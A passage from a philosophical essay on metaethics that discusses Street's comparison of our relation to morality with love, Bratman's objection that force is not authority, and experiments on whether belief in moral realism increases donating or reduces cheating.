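The charge also creates a difficulty for Street. On her view, the man has a reason to comfort his partner because of what he values, so he might have no reason if his values changed enough. Telling his partner this would hardly be more romantic than telling her about non-natural truths. Street can say that he values *her*, not his own valuing. He therefore wants someone to look after her even if he stops caring, and this gives him a reason now to avoid becoming a man who wouldn't. But if he did become that man, and nothing he still valued gave him a reason to comfort her, Street couldn't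 say that he was overlooking one.

### Love as a model

Street accepts this contingency and compares our relation to morality with love. A woman may know that she met her husband only because she missed a train, and that otherwise she would have married someone else. Knowing this doesn't make her love him any less, and she doesn't think strangers are irrational for not loving him.

Discoveries about how a love began do sometimes undermine it. If a woman learns that her husband arranged the missed train that led to their meeting, and lied about it for years, she may well leave him. The discovery weakens her love because it shows that he isn't the person she took him for. Learning that they met only because she missed a train by accident would not show that. Similarly, a father who learns that natural selection favoured parental love has learned nothing bad about his daughter. Evolutionary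 history is a greater threat to distrust of outsiders, because the distrust usually rests on beliefs about what outsiders are like, and the history suggests that people would have felt it even where those beliefs were false.

Michael Bratman objects that the analogy accounts for the force of our values but not their authority. A woman might be unable to stop loving a man who beats her, even if she thinks she would be better off without that love, and the strength of her feeling doesn't settle whether she should go back to him. If morality is compelling only in this way, it may move us without giving us any reason to obey.

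This is a serious objection to relying only on the feeling of being compelled, but Street can appeal to more than that feeling. On her view, a love gives a person reasons if it survives scrutiny from the rest of what she values. This woman's love probably doesn't, since she may also value her safety, her children's safety and her self-respect. Bratman's own work suggests a similar test, in which a desire has authority for a person when it fits the policies by which she governs her life over time, not when it is merely strong. Nora's devotion to her choir would pass both tests. Passing them gives it authority over Nora only, which is less than a realist wants, but her life doesn't need more to be meaningful to her.

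The analogy with love fits morality less well. A wife can accept that nobody else has to love her husband, but people who condemn torture usually think the torturer has to stop, whatever he cares about. Love is therefore a better model for what makes a life worth living than for what people may demand of each other.

### Experiments on belief and behaviour

Whether people behave differently when they believe in objective values is partly an empirical question. The psychologists Liane Young and A. J. Durwin studied it in *Moral Realism as Moral Motivation* (2013). In their first experiment, a canvasser asked passers-by to donate to a charity for poor children. The canvasser first asked some of them whether they agreed that certain things are just right or wrong, wherever a person comes from. The canvasser asked others whether culture and upbringing shape our morals, so that moral questions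 have no absolute right answers. A third group heard neither question.

People who heard the realist question were twice as likely to donate as people in either of the other groups. In a second, online experiment, people who had considered realism said they would give more to a charity of their choice than people who had considered anti-realism.

If the street result is genuine, it suggests that a reminder of realism increased giving, not that doubt reduced it, since people who heard the anti-realist question gave about as often as those who heard no question. But the realist question may have worked simply by bringing right and wrong to mind, or by making it awkward to refuse a stranger after agreeing with her about morality. The anti-realist question combined the claim that our values have cultural causes with the claim that there are no right answers, and the first doesn't imply the second.

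Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak reported a similar pattern the same year. People who had read an argument for moral relativism cheated more in a raffle than people who had read one for moral absolutism. The result supports the general idea, but the study isn't a replication, because it used different materials and measured a different behaviour.

Experiments that try to change conduct by briefly changing a philosophical belief also have a poor record. In 2008, Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that people cheated more after reading a passage that denied free will. When Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues repeated this work in 2020, they found no reliable effect on cheating. Young and Durwin's result therefore deserves little weight without large, direct replications. Even if it were replicated, it wouldn't test Kahane's prediction, which is about people who sincerely believe that nothing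 is worth doing. A canvasser's question is very unlikely to have convinced anyone of that.
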